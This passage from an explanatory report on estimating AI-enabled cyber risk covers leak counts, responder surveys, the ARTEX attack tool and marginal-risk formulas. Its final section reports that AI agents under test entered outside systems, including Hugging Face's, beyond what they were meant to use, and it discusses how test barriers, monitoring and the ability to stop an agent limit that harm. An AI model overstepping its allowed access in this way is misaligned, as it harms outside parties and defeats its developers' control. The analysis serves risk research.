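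A different count shows a much smaller increase. The research company behind the figures on small Japanese firms recorded 454 leaks from January to September and another 31 by 13 October. The daily rate rose from about 1.7 to 2.4, or about 40%. The company's count may lag behind the regulator's, or include fewer duplicates and minor incidents. The two sources would give very different estimates of the number of successful attacks.

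The regulator's figures give some indication of severity. Leaks known to affect more than 100,000 people made up 5.6% of reports in September and 5.4% in October, so the mix of small and large leaks barely changed, although the size was still unknown in almost a quarter of the October reports. The number of people affected is also a poor measure of financial damage, since a leaked list of email addresses and a set of medical records can cover the same number of people.

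Companies that respond to cyberattacks disagree about the rise as well. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* reports on a Reuters survey of 16 cyber, technology and insurance firms. Most reported dramatic increases in October, but Sophos and Huntress had as many incidents as a year earlier. Rapid7's total rose 41% while its number of severe incidents stayed level. If the extra attacks are mostly minor, multiplying the new total by the old average damage would overestimate the harm.

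Some firms counted requests for help, which can rise faster than attacks when responders are busy. A victim turned away by one firm will probably call another, and both firms may record the request. Sygnia turned away as many victims in one day as in the first half of the year, and those victims must have added to other firms' figures.

The same survey describes a ransomware gang that told a victim it was too busy to collect its payment. This suggests that collecting ransoms had become the gang's bottleneck. If so, more break-ins would bring the gang little extra income, but the victims would still have to pay for recovery. Ransom income and recovery costs therefore need separate estimates.

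A single large theft can cause more harm than thousands of ordinary attacks. On 29 October, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, each successful attack causes a loss of $0.8 million, so it would take 7,500 successful attacks to match that theft.

National totals come closer to measuring damage but usually don't separate out the damage due to AI. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* gives the NCSC's estimate that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year. Researchers could use this figure to check a risk model's estimate of total damage, but not its estimate of marginal risk.

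### How much of the rise is due to AI

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the recent Japanese attacks as powered by AI, but the regulator's table doesn't mention AI. The sharp rise in October followed the spread of ARTEX and similar tools, and officials and companies in several countries reported more automated attacks at about the same time. AI is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the rise. But reports in Japan had already been increasing before September, and timing alone can't show what share of the attacks used AI.

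Investigators sometimes have more direct evidence. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool's name can appear in the labels on its traffic, and that agents retry failed requests faster than people do. But attackers can change the labels, and ordinary automated tools also work quickly. Even Amazon, which observed the agents in its decoys, had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved.

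People can also blame AI too readily. The FBI's November alert coincided with failures at Microsoft, American banks and the aviation authority, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials hadn't linked any of the outages to the tool. A database that counted every incident from that week as AI-enabled would exaggerate the risk.

Fraud figures may instead understate AI's role. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI could confirm AI's involvement in $632 million, or about 7%, of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams in 2025, but warned that its figures for AI could be too low. Victims may never learn that a convincing voice was synthetic.

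Even if researchers could identify every attack that used AI, that alone wouldn't tell them the marginal risk. Suppose AI appears in 40% of successful attacks, but half of those would have succeeded without it. Then AI caused only 20% of all successful attacks. To estimate how many would have succeeded anyway, researchers need a comparison, such as similar attackers without access to the tool or the same group's results before it adopted AI. None of the autumn reports includes such a comparison.

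### Harm without a malicious user

All these records concern people who intended to attack somebody. In 2026, however, AI agents that developers were testing also got into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, without anyone having to intend harm. The developers wanted to measure or train the agents, but the agents went beyond the systems they were meant to use.

Most of the risk models in the earlier sections leave this out. They begin with an actor who chooses a target. The worm study multiplies capability by willingness, so if nobody is willing to attack, its estimated risk is zero, however capable the agent is. To avoid a related problem, Guru and colleagues added the parts of their risk score instead of multiplying them. They imagined an inexperienced user who accidentally gets an AI model to produce an exploit that could power a worm. Multiplying by a score for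 malicious intent would hide that danger, because the user has no such intent.

For agents under test, a better starting point is:

**expected annual harm = agent runs × chance that a run enters an outside system × average damage**

Suppose, to use invented figures, a developer runs agents two million times a year and one run in 500,000 gets into an outside system. The developer should expect four incidents a year. If each causes $1 million in harm, the expected harm is $4 million a year. If stronger agents made an incident ten times as likely, or the developer ran ten times as many tests, expected harm would rise to $40 million a year without any increase in crime.

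These incidents can't happen without the agents, so the baseline for this pathway is close to zero and practically all of the harm is marginal risk. The harm also begins before release, so refusing suspicious customers doesn't prevent it. Evaluators often switch off a model's cyber safeguards to measure its full ability, so the relevant protections are the barriers around the test, monitoring of the agent, and the ability to stop it quickly.

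Developers can estimate part of this risk from their own records of how many agents they run and which incidents they found, without guessing how many strangers are willing to attack. But if their monitoring detects only half of the incidents, the true rate is twice the recorded one. The records will omit an agent that reaches an outside system unnoticed, just as a list of banned accounts omits an undetected criminal.
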